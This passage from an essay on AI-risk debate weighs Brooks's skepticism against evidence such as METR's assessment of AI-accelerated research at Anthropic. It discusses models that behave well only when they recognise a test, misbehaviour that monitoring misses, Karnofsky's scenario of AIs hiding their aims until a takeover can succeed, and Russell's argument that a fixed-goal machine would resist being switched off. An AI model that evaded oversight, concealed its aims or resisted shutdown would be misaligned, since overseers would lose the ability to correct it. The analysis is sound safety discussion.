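which passes 3.5 billion, roughly the number of workers in the world, in the ninth year, 2039. An AI that wanted to do without people could manage with far fewer, since it wouldn't need to replace hairdressers or teachers. On the other hand, humanoids would have to become good enough by the end of 2027, and their record so far gives little reason to expect that.

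Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Governments might forbid it, for example. Binder expects regulation to slow the change but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors.

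Brooks is right that an AI couldn't suddenly have a robot workforce, even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Building one would probably take at least several years. But slow progress in the past doesn't imply that a robot workforce is decades away, unless AGI is itself decades away or turns out to be little help with robots.

### Will merely annoying machines come first?

Brooks answers Hollywood scenarios by arguing that annoying and grumpy machines will come before dangerous ones, which will give people time to adjust. His argument has persuaded some people outside robotics. In the 2023 essay *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders cited Brooks for the view that people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course.

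Brooks is very likely right that less dangerous machines will come before any that could overthrow a government. Chatbots that invent court cases, for example, have arrived well before any such machine. But this order doesn't determine how long each stage will last or whether people will use the time well.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses a story from nuclear physics to show how fast expert opinion can go out of date. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story also partly supports Brooks, because turning Szilard's idea into a working reactor took nine more years, and building a bomb took twelve.

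AI research might have shorter delays, because AI can help with it. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

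According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

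METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, AI's help raised Anthropic's pace from about 1.2 times its old level to 2 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

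The two longest of Brooks's four time scales, for deployment and for reshaping the economy, don't apply when a company uses its own model in its own laboratory, which is a problem for his argument. The company doesn't need to persuade customers or rewire factories, and it can use a model it hasn't released.

The assessment doesn't show that AI progress is about to become sudden. Twice the old pace is still gradual, since an advance that would have taken ten years would take five. The assessment also applies to tasks with clear answers, and models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research depends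 on such judgment, people could remain the bottleneck for some time.

Large jumps in capability can also happen without much help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzed one that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff wouldn't explain the advance publicly, so outsiders had no way to predict it.

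Secrecy makes it harder for people to adjust in time. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other AI developers. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used one of the private figures to calculate a speed-up factor of 1.97.

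Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, but couldn't be sure even with unusual access to the company.

### What misbehaving models tell us

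The annoying machines Brooks expects would serve as warnings only if people noticed them and drew the right lesson. One incident people could learn from is a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in that incident. Incidents like this support Brooks's view that people will encounter badly behaved AI before AI that could take over.

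An AI agent may break a rule because it misread its instructions or pursued its assigned task too single-mindedly, so such incidents aren't evidence that current models want power. To show that an agent has a lasting aim, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same unwanted end across many different tasks, including when doing so hurt its performance on them.

It is also hard to tell from the incidents people know about how many they have missed. Suppose a company catches nine cases of misbehavior. If its monitoring catches 90 percent of all cases, there were ten and it missed one. If it catches only 10 percent, there were

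9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 cases

and it missed 81. The nine known cases look the same either way.

Models that can recognize a test make this worse, because they may behave well only while people are checking. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was low. But it worried that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the assessment, and that some misbehavior might have gone undetected. Karnofsky's later interview covered the possibility of an "AI Chernobyl" that nobody notices.

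Karnofsky had also explained in 2022 why warnings might stop when they matter most. He compared a takeover to a revolution, in which people who expect to lose mostly keep quiet until they see a real chance of winning. In his main scenario, companies willingly spread AI throughout the economy for years. A few incidents occur, but none is bad enough to make anyone stop. This scenario is as gradual as the future Brooks describes, but it ends badly because people get used to the machines and misread their good behavior.

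That scenario requires AI systems that can plan over years, conceal their aims and keep those aims fixed, and nobody has shown that current models can do all of this. Machines without these abilities would make mistakes that people could see, as Brooks expects. So his reassurance is more convincing for faulty machines than for machines that can hide their aims and wait to act on them.

### Understanding people without caring about them

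Brooks objected to the paper-clip story, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Stuart Russell replied directly in *Human Compatible* and in an article based on the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell).

Russell accepts that the machine Brooks describes might understand perfectly well that its plan would harm people. But if the best plan for reaching the goal people gave it would harm them, the harm must involve something they value but left out of the goal, so the machine has no reason to avoid it. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which will go to whatever address a passenger enters. Making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

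He argued that, by the same reasoning, a machine with a fixed goal would resist being switched off even if it had no fear of death.

Russell did find "useful clues" in Brooks's objection. A machine that changed the color of the sky as a side effect of some project and ignored everyone's distress would seem stupid to us. He explained that people care about what others want and know they don't fully understand it. He proposed building machines the same way, with the sole aim of satisfying human preferences and with uncertainty about what those preferences are.

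An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it would cost the owner 20. If the machine goes ahead without asking, it expects

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If it lets the owner stop a bad plan, it expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So the machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10 points, it would expect asking only to cause a delay. The idea works only if the owner can recognize a bad plan and engineers can build a machine that really aims to satisfy its owner's preferences.

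Russell clearly wins this exchange, because Brooks said that such a machine was impossible and Russell described how one could exist. But Russell also calls the behavior "inevitable", which is true only of machines that pursue a fixed and incomplete goal. Nobody writes down a complete goal for an LLM. Developers train it on human writing and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks approve of. That may give it something like concern for what people want, or only teach it to produce answers that earn approval. Neither Russell's argument nor an LLM's ability to explain human values very well shows which of these happens.

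### Is it too early to work on a distant danger?

Even if a takeover were decades away, people might need to start preparing now, because the right time to start depends on how long preparation will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Russell asks readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take.

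The comparison is a little unfair to Brooks, since the asteroid is certain to hit and he thinks an AI takeover is unlikely. He could also object that astronomers know what an asteroid is, whereas in 2014 nobody knew what AGI would look like, so early safety work might have been useless. That objection was serious at the time, but it is much weaker now that researchers can study agents that write software, break into computers and sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test. Future systems may work differently, but methods for monitoring today's agents, or for checking what a company reports about them, don't depend on progress in robot dexterity.
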